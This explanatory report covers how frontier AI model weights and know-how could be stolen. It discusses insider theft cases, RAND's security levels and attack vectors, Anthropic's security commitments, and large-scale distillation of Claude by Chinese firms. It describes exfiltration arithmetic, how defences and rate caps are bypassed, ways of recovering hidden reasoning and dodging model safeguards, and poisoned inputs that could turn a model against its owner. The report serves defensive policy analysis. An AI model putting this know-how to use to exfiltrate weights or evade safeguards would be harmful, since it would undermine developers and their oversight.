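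The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related firms and the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which it accused of funding Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Under the current ruling, Ding stole for his own company and then offered its services to the state, although people often cite him as an example of Chinese state espionage.

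Chenguang Gong, a chip design manager in California, used a cruder method. His employer made infrared sensors for the American military, and in the spring of 2023 he moved more than 3,600 of its files to personal storage devices, about half of them after he had accepted a job with a competitor. The stolen designs included technology for detecting missile launches. Gong agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty, and a judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Like Ding, he had sought money from Chinese talent programmes and copied files that his job allowed him to open.

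### What each defence stops, and what it costs

The most obvious precaution is to let fewer people read the weights. Suppose that each of n people with access has a chance q of stealing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of being the source of a theft in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft is 9.5 percent for a company that gives 1,000 people access and 0.5 percent for one that gives access to 50. Nobody has measured the risk per person, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of people matters. The real gain from cutting access is probably smaller, since a state can concentrate on the 50 people who remain, and the LastPass breach shows that even four can be too many if one of them is careless. Cutting access also slows research, because researchers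 who lose it have to ask colleagues to run experiments for them. The loss is worse for interpretability researchers, who study how a network works inside, because their work involves reading the weights themselves.

Requiring two people to approve each use of the weights stops a thief who acts alone or a hacker who has captured one employee's login. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) described plans for a version of this in which nobody would have standing access to weights. Employees would have to confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary access. Such a rule fails if two people conspire, or if the second approves whatever the first sends. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did so because Ding asked. An engineer who receives thirty requests a day from people he likes will probably approve them all. The requests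 also slow everyone down, especially when a service fails at night and the other approver is asleep.

A company can instead keep the weights inside a protected environment, where staff use them through tools that return results but don't let anyone copy the file. Anthropic's plans included research tools of this kind. Of the five defences, this one does the most against ordinary staff, because even a disloyal or hacked researcher has no way to get the file out. But the administrators who build and maintain the environment can usually open it, and a technician at the host may be able to attack the machines directly. The environment also makes research less convenient, because researchers can't install a new program without permission or move a model to a machine where a bug is easier to find. AI companies compete on speed, so a security team that proposes this is asking managers to slow down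 their highest-paid employees.

Logs take up less of researchers' time, and they can deter a thief who expects someone to read them. But Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, and nobody connected them until there was another reason to suspect him. Such a delay is worse when weights are stolen, because a company that discovers the copy a month later cannot get it back. Logs work better with an automatic block on large transfers, or with decoys. Anthropic planned to plant fake weights in its systems, since anyone who opens a decoy comes under suspicion. An administrator who can edit the logs can still hide a theft, and close monitoring is unpleasant for the great majority of employees, who are honest.

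Vetting means investigating people before they get access, and ideally again at intervals. It can expose false identities, large debts and undisclosed employers. But it mostly covers a person's past, and Ding had been at Google for three years before the first upload. Vetting also produces many false alarms, because thieves are rare. If one of 1,000 employees is a thief, an investigation that flags 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people would flag about 51 people, each with a less than 2 percent chance of being the thief. The company could spend months investigating each of them, or deny them all access, including about 50 honest people.

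### What clearances did for the NSA and the CIA

Intelligence agencies vet people far more thoroughly than any company can. Their investigators interview neighbours and former colleagues, examine finances and foreign contacts, and give many applicants polygraph tests, which American law bars most private employers from using. A company also has no access to the government's files on foreign agents.

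Edward Snowden had passed such checks. He was a contractor with a top-secret clearance who administered NSA computer systems in Hawaii, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators and later a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent. These measures limit access and do not depend on judging character better.

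They did not expose Harold Martin, another cleared contractor, who had been taking classified material home from the NSA and other agencies for about two decades. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, and prosecutors estimated that he had up to 50 terabytes of digital data, equal to 50 copies of a one-terabyte model. The size of a weights file therefore offers little protection from an insider who can plug in a storage device and walk out with it. Size offers more protection in a commercial data centre, where researchers work remotely and never touch the machines.

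Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), stole a collection of its hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks published much of it in 2017. The CIA's own reviewers could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They conceded that if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not know of the loss. A state that stole model weights would also keep quiet, so the developer might not know of the theft.

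Vetting probably lowers q a good deal. Agencies have cleared a very large number of people, and the public knows of only a handful of losses on this scale, though the CIA's admission is a reason not to rely on that count. The agencies also have a deterrent that companies lack. Schulte received 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes, while Ding received less than one year. But a company that vets its staff still needs defences against a thief who passes vetting.

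### The insiders whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic has stated more openly than most developers which insiders its security does not aim to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* groups protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The edition that took effect on 14 May 2025 commits the company to being "highly protected" at that level against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees.

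A footnote then excluded two groups of employees: those whom a state had compromised, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who always has access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes unskilled employees who have that access. The previous edition had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days later it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in effect, and critics accused it of lowering the standard just in time to meet it.

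Anthropic explains its reasons in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 is meant to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks theft is less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject. It adds that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly change the risk. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a company can fix a jailbreak once it finds out, whereas one employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards for good. The argument also doesn't cover theft by states, because ASL-3 did not claim to stop a state that targeted the company.

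Critics also disagreed with Anthropic about who counts as an insider. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic argued that only people who work at Anthropic are insiders. Staff at Amazon and Google, which host Anthropic's models, would then be ordinary attackers, whom Anthropic had promised to protect against. The critic doubted that Anthropic was protected, since people at those companies can get to the machines and their executives might help.

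Someone from Anthropic first answered that the policy did not cover this threat. He later said that he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, but could not say why the definition referred to systems instead. He said that Anthropic had promised to stop attackers such as the hosting company's staff, who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights, and that his impression was that it could. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own administrators cannot access customers' data, and that outside testers found no gap in the design. The critic replied that someone with physical access to the hardware has other ways in.

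If the footnote excludes host staff, Anthropic's promise leaves out many more people than most readers would guess. If it doesn't, Anthropic has promised to stop people with physical access to the machines, and its assurance depends partly on other companies' security. The literal definition may also exclude a large part of Anthropic's own research staff, since much AI research consists of running jobs on machines that process weights. The public doesn't know how many people that is.

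Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The July 2026 edition lists what the whole industry should do once AI can do the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that by then no one at a company, including the chief executive, should be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe, even with malicious intent and the greatest possible access. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It does plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also intends to monitor AI systems as insiders, since AI agents now have much the same access as employees.

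### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Many of the people who build American AI models were born abroad. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research group on China's economy, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China and 37 percent from the United States. When officials warn of Chinese insiders, some companies and politicians conclude that Chinese-born staff should have less access or none.

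The objection is that this punishes people for where they were born, and American experience gives it weight. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that soon reached university researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Chinese university while working on NASA projects, but never with spying. A judge acquitted him on every count (order reproduced in LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021), and the Department ended the Initiative in 2022. In a survey that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72 percent of researchers of Chinese descent at American universities said they did not feel safe there. Researchers who leave sometimes take their skills to China, which then gains their expertise without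 having to recruit an insider.

People who favour closer scrutiny answer that states do not choose their targets at random. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and China's security services can put pressure on relatives in China in ways they cannot on relatives in the United States. This is true, and a company would be foolish to ignore it, but being more exposed to pressure does not mean that someone is likely to steal.

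Birthplace is a poor test for finding thieves. Suppose 1,000 people at a company have access, 400 of them born in China. Suppose also that five are thieves, which is unrealistically high, and that four of the five were born in China. Ninety-nine percent of the Chinese-born staff would be honest. If the company removed all 400, it would lose 396 honest people and still have one thief. Snowden, Martin and Schulte were all born in the United States. American law also forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin.

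Two-person approval and a protected environment avoid the problem because they apply to everyone with access, so the company doesn't have to guess who is disloyal. Checks for a second employer and for repeated uploads to a personal account, which might have caught Ding early, don't depend on birthplace either. Exposed employees most need a safe way to report an approach. An engineer whose parents have had a visit from the security services is much more likely to tell his employer if he expects help than if he expects to lose his access.

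## How well are the leading developers' weights protected, and what would stop a determined state?

No leading AI company has shown that it could keep its weights from a state that made stealing them a top priority, and Anthropic has conceded that its own security is not good enough to do so. Such a state can bribe a technician for the layout of a network, break in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and try a burglary if both fail. Blocking one method does little good while others still work, so a company has to defend against many at once.

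The usual list comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), which aims to give companies and governments a common vocabulary. The paper also introduced the five-level scale that the Financial Times used in its report on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND counted 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could help a thief reach the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. Fifteen are ordinary computer intrusion. A thief can run code on the victim's machines through a software flaw, capture an employee's login, break the system that checks logins, or bypass the main defences by finding a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. Five more are specific to AI, including distillation and requests worded so that the software around the model runs the attacker's code.

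Most of the other 18 need people or equipment in the right place. Spies can pick up the faint signals that computers give off, tamper with equipment before the company buys it, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. RAND also lists an armed break-in and a military takeover, though no company could do much to stop a takeover. Some methods are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.

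RAND listed a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that are still secret. Outsiders can't check the secret cases, but excluding them would have left out some methods that only states use.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the skill, money and backing behind an operation. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

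| Level | Operations it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login, commercial security products, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies; access only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
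| SL4 | Most standard operations of the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights while in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

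RAND's classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same agency can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations. OC4 covers the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful to which it gives top priority. A company at SL4 would probably stop a foreign intelligence service that treated its weights as one target among many, but probably not the same service if its president had made them a top priority.

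Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop most attackers in the class it is meant to resist, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND proposes the layers as a defense against attackers whose methods are unknown. If a state has an even chance of getting through any one layer, its chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. These figures assume the layers are independent. A state would first look for an administrator whose login opens several of them. If one login opens three of the eight, the company effectively has six layers, and the state's chance of getting through is four times as high.

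### How far the ratings rest on judgment

The levels are based mostly on carefully collected expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 in the study's conclusion): six government security specialists, six security industry experts, two specialists on insiders, and 18 current or former employees of leading AI companies. The AI company interviewees know their own defences well but probably know less about what foreign services can do.

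The experts scored the methods for each class of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible). A score roughly estimates the chance that a single operation could use the method successfully to get closer to the weights at an average technology company with SL1 security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published score is therefore RAND's judgment of the central opinion, not a true average. RAND overruled experts only where known cases contradicted them.

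A security level must include a defence against any attack method that scores above 1 for the matching class. Eight methods score 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can reach SL3 without defending against them.

These scores can't supply the theft hazard, because they describe one attempt at one step of a theft, from a company with basic defences.

The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The leading companies are nearly safe already if the optimists are right, while a company that spends billions on SL5 is wasting most of it if the pessimists are. RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its scores understate the threat from states. Most state operations that its government contacts knew of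 had never become public, and a state that has already paid to find a flaw in a popular program can use it again for very little. These reasons cast doubt on the optimists' view but don't settle how much SL5 would help.

### Where the companies stand

Two unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. That rating is a judgment about a loosely defined level, because RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance and not as a standard. It is still informative, since the experts' disputes about SL3 were over details. At face value, it means that a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee would probably fail to steal the weights from a company at SL3 and might succeed at one just below it. Either company would be one level short of stopping a state's routine operations and two short of stopping its most determined ones.

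Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the company's ASL-3 protections. It rates the risk that Anthropic's models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. That rating concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources, so it is not evidence that the weights are safe from espionage. ASL-3 is also not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which is meant to hold against the insiders whom Anthropic's 2025 policy left out.

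Other developers have published targets. In the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended defences at about SL2 for a model that could give attackers serious help, and about SL4 for one that could automate AI research. In a draft policy of February 2025, xAI said it intended to stop motivated thieves other than states. Meta promised the same month to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them.

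In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, such as moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and hiring outside teams to attack the defences. They thought a company that prioritised these measures could complete most of them within about a year. Two and a half years later, two of the richest AI companies still seem to be at roughly the security level those measures belong to. They may not have been negligent, since they have had to protect far more models, staff and data centres each year. But their pace is a reason to distrust confident timetables for reaching the harder levels.

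### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to allow time for better protection. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he called the delay a precaution and not a response to any incident.

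Anthropic is using the delay in training its next model partly to set up restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, replaced some outside software with its own, and begun moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

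The 18,000 fixes are weak evidence of good security, because a company that looks harder finds more flaws, and a thief may need only one that it missed. Replacing outside software closes routes of attack like the SolarWinds update, but in-house software has flaws too. RAND advised companies at SL1 to rely on existing products because their own would probably add more flaws than they removed. It reserved its strictest limits on suppliers for SL5. Anthropic is probably large enough to write safe replacements, though it will have to keep maintaining them.

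The restricted environments probably matter most, and they are also a reason to delay the training run. Nobody can steal the next model's weights before they exist, and if the new environments are ready before the run begins, those weights never have to be stored in the old ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run start in January. But Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic moved something. Outsiders have less reason to be confident in the quality of the new defences, because a prospectus doesn't test them.

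### What a cap on outgoing data buys

A limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights still works when an intruder is already inside. If a model takes up S bytes and the link carries r bits a second, the thief needs

t = 8S / r

seconds to send it out. The one-terabyte model from the earlier examples comes to 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second the transfer takes about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days. Compression shortens these times, since a thief who squeezes each weight into half a byte, at some cost in quality, has only half as much to send.

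The extra time makes even mediocre detection useful. If the security team has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing the intruder, he has about a 95 percent chance of finishing undetected on the faster link and less than a 1 percent chance on the slower one. RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware because an intruder who controls the servers could switch off a software limit.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping the rate at which data can leave. Some called it an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views could be right for different systems. A research cluster that sends out test scores and graphs might manage with 1 megabit a second. A chatbot service that sends 100 million answers a day, at 2,000 bytes each, sends 200 gigabytes a day, a fifth of the size of the weights.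 A cap that allowed this traffic would let a thief take the whole model in five days, but only by using the entire allowance and cutting off the customers. With a tenth of the allowance, he could take it in 50 days.

A cap on outbound bandwidth works much better for a company that keeps few copies of the weights, because each copy has its own cap. A state that got into ten sites, each capped at 1 megabit a second, could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in nine days. A cap can't stop a person from walking out with a drive, so RAND's SL5 also includes strict rules to keep even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

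### What SL5 would ask for

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that the most advanced measures might take, for example, five years to develop and install. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to turn SL5 into specifications in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, which wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

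The March 2026 draft is meant to protect against a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its 43 controls add to the American government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a company that carried out all 43 would still need many others.

The company would keep its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be stored there in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave, though the task force has yet to choose the rate. Anything too large to send under that limit would travel on encrypted drives. Spies have long targeted couriers, so the company would have to keep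 the keys well away from the drives.

**Buildings.** The machines would be kept in rooms built to the American rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. These rooms are shielded against stray signals and normally have no windows. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, would enter through interlocking doors and could never be there alone.

**Chips.** AI chips would encrypt the data passing between them, refuse to run unsigned code, and stop the host computer from reading their memory. Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. A company that wants better protection in its chips by 2028 has to ask for it while the manufacturer is still designing them.

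Training data or documents from outside could carry hidden instructions that make the model act against its owner. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen all incoming data, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Researchers are also working on hardware to protect weights. Banks already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without revealing it, and RAND recommended developing a similar device that would run a model without revealing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes hardware protection for weights in its research agenda, and describes defending weights against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

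Running a finished model securely may be easier than developing one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre with one-way network links and mathematically verified components, and concludes that companies could build it now with proven technology. The paper recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it would have fixed software, few connections and little physical access. These limits would prevent most research, which involves changing the model and the software around it.

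### The price in research speed

The SL5 draft would make researchers' daily work harder. It bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so an engineer could not open the model, change a line and immediately see the result. Every program would have to pass tests and be signed before it could touch the weights. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would need to exchange far more data than the cap allows. For one kind of training, the task force speculatively suggests carrying drives between the sites once a day instead.

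The draft tries to spare researchers some of this. They could run experiments outside the enclaves, on confined machines, with code that had not been fully reviewed. A powerful model inside could send out a short plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues also expect more of leading models' value to come from doing AI research inside the company, and a model that serves no customers is far easier to isolate.

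This would be less help to a company that earns its revenue from customers, because it has to put copies of its model on internet-connected machines to serve them. In 2024 RAND thought it infeasible to protect such copies against the most capable states. The company could keep its best model in an enclave and sell an older one, but it would give up revenue while its rivals sold their best.

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures expected to reduce productivity most. A hypothetical company with a 12-month lead over a foreign rival would lose 2.4 months of progress a year if SL5 slowed its research by 20 percent, while a theft would erase the whole lead. Judged by the lead alone, the rules are worth having if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If the lead were only four months, they would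 have to cut it by more than 60 points, which is hardly possible unless theft is otherwise likely.

The example leaves out what the thief might do with the model. If the model could help to build weapons or break encryption, a government would want the rules even if the company calculated that they weren't in its own interest. The example also leaves out domestic competitors, who would overtake a company that adopted SL5 alone. Amodei described even six weeks as a significant delay given the competition, and he wants laws that bind every leading developer.

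### What only a government can supply

RAND expected companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues point to several kinds of help that companies can't easily buy. A company can make employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance form, and interview people who know them, but it can't search the government's files. The NSA certifies encryption devices for classified traffic to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A government programme that vets chip suppliers is also closed to companies without government contracts.

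The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities. The task force lists as an open question whether such a certificate means much. There is reason to doubt it, because refusing to sign may delay a training run on which the company has spent heavily, and the security chief, unlike an outside inspector, answers to the company's managers.

Advance warning may help more than any of this. An agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn that a state has chosen to target a particular company, or knows of a flaw in a particular program, before the company could find out for itself. Without such help, a security team has to plan mostly from published cases.

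Government help also has drawbacks. An agency that vets staff and inspects buildings gains influence over whom a company hires. The task force has not settled how to screen people who aren't American citizens, and the industry employs many of them. Companies in other countries would need help from their own governments, which they may have reason to fear. RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organisations.

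### Why know-how is harder to contain

Even a perfect enclave protects only the weights and whatever else the company keeps in it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend still holds, a state that learned a year's worth of these improvements could get nearly three times as much out of the chips it already had. This would be especially useful to a state that can't buy enough advanced chips.

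Limiting outgoing data does little to protect know-how, because know-how takes up so little space. The cap that would make a terabyte of weights take 93 days to copy out would let a 50-kilobyte memo through in less than half a second. A thief may not even need the network, because he can learn a method from a conversation at a conference or a glance at a colleague's screen. Linwei Ding got his employer's secrets out by pasting text into a note-taking program. Methods are also harder to confine than weights, which can stay on a few servers, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

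Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways in which know-how can leak. The people they consulted rated those that depend on human contact as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some leaks involve no thief, since an employee can say too much in a talk or to a friend at another company.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two lower levels of the study's scale, the measures are ordinary good practice and cost little. At the top two, companies would need isolated and shielded offices, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The study predicts that protecting this knowledge would conflict with productivity more than protecting weights would, because the rules would have to cover people's conversations and daily work. The rules could also drive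 away the researchers whose ideas the company wanted to protect.

A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. It might hold its weights at level four and its know-how at level two if it thinks spies are mainly after the weights. That is sensible against a thief who only wants to use the current model, but riskier against a state with its own chips and engineers, which could apply a stolen method to every model it trains afterwards. An expert who examines stolen weights may also be able to work out part of how the developer built the model.

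## Can a state get the same capability without the weights?

A state that can't steal a model can try to imitate it, and most of the defences around the weights do nothing to stop that. By Anthropic's count, Chinese companies sent its Claude models well over a hundred million requests in 2026 to train their own models on the answers. China also has strong researchers who would make progress without training on other models' answers. Its best published models trail the leading American models by three to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and how.

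### How one model learns from another

The quickest form of imitation is distillation. A large "teacher" model can pass its skills to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A rival can do the same with another developer's model if it can buy access or get it by deception.

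The distiller picks a skill, say repairing faulty software, and writes a large number of requests that call for it. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student, which must already be a working model, on the pairs of request and answer. A training program goes through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and checks how probable the student thought that token was. If x is the request and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the program adjusts the student's weights to lower

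L = −(1/T) Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where q is the probability that the student gave to each token. An answer that the student would have written anyway changes almost nothing, and one that surprises it changes a lot. Pre-training works in the same way on ordinary text. But ordinary text contains few patient, step-by-step solutions to hard problems, and a teacher will write them to order.

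Those steps are more useful to a distiller than the final answers because they show the student how to reach an answer. Developers therefore hide a model's reasoning or show customers only a summary. A distiller can also have the teacher score the student's attempts, then train the student towards higher scores. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models alarmed American investors in early 2025, used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

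### What the student doesn't learn

Distillation works best for skills that show in the text of an answer, such as coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation also improves the student model's general reasoning, and that this can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The paper gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

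The student doesn't get the teacher's safeguards, since a distiller has no reason to collect refusals. It also doesn't get the teacher's size or facts that never came up in the answers, so a weak student stays weak in whatever the distiller didn't ask about. Distillation doesn't reveal how the developer built the teacher. Imitation alone can't take the student past the teacher's level, because L is lowest when the student writes exactly what the teacher would have written. A distiller needs its own research to get ahead.

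The main limit on distillation is that it requires querying the model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. To match a model that a company uses only internally, like those behind the cryptography findings of December 2026, a foreign state has to steal the weights or do the research itself. Guarding the weights protects much less once a developer sells access to the model over a network.

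### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

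By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Models it makes | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
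| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | GLM | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and the company trained three generations of Qwen on the responses. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock. At 2,000 bytes each, the answers total about 300 gigabytes. They left as ordinary customer traffic, so a cap on data leaving the servers would not have caught the campaign.

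Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the reasoning that Anthropic hides from Claude's customers. Claude sends customers a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so that it can continue from there in a later request. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. They also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data on one person in Chengdu. He thought he was using a Chinese model, but the data went to an American company.

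Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter limits on selling chips to China. But its account is detailed, it names large companies that could contradict it, and OpenAI gave the House Select Committee on China a similar account of DeepSeek in February, according to Just Security. The campaigns almost certainly happened, but how much they helped is much less clear, partly because the totals include exchanges that were not used to train a model on Claude's answers. Most of Zhipu's traffic was for cleaning up material it had already collected. As of February, DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, had made less than one percent of the exchanges. Measuring the benefit would require comparing one of these models with a version trained without Claude's answers, and nobody has published such a comparison.

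A company's safeguards can stop a distiller from copying its model, but they may only send the distiller to a less protected one. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled its attempts. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

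### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

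The advisory is weaker corroboration of Anthropic's account than it looks, because it repeats some of the company's findings, such as MiniMax's 24-hour switch. But it also covers other American developers' models and names a sixth company, StepFun, that Anthropic had not. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so if the allegation is right, a distiller can use a new model within weeks.

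The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run only. Most of the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the first version of V3, so they can only have helped with later versions. Some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed to the first version, but the public summaries don't show how much.

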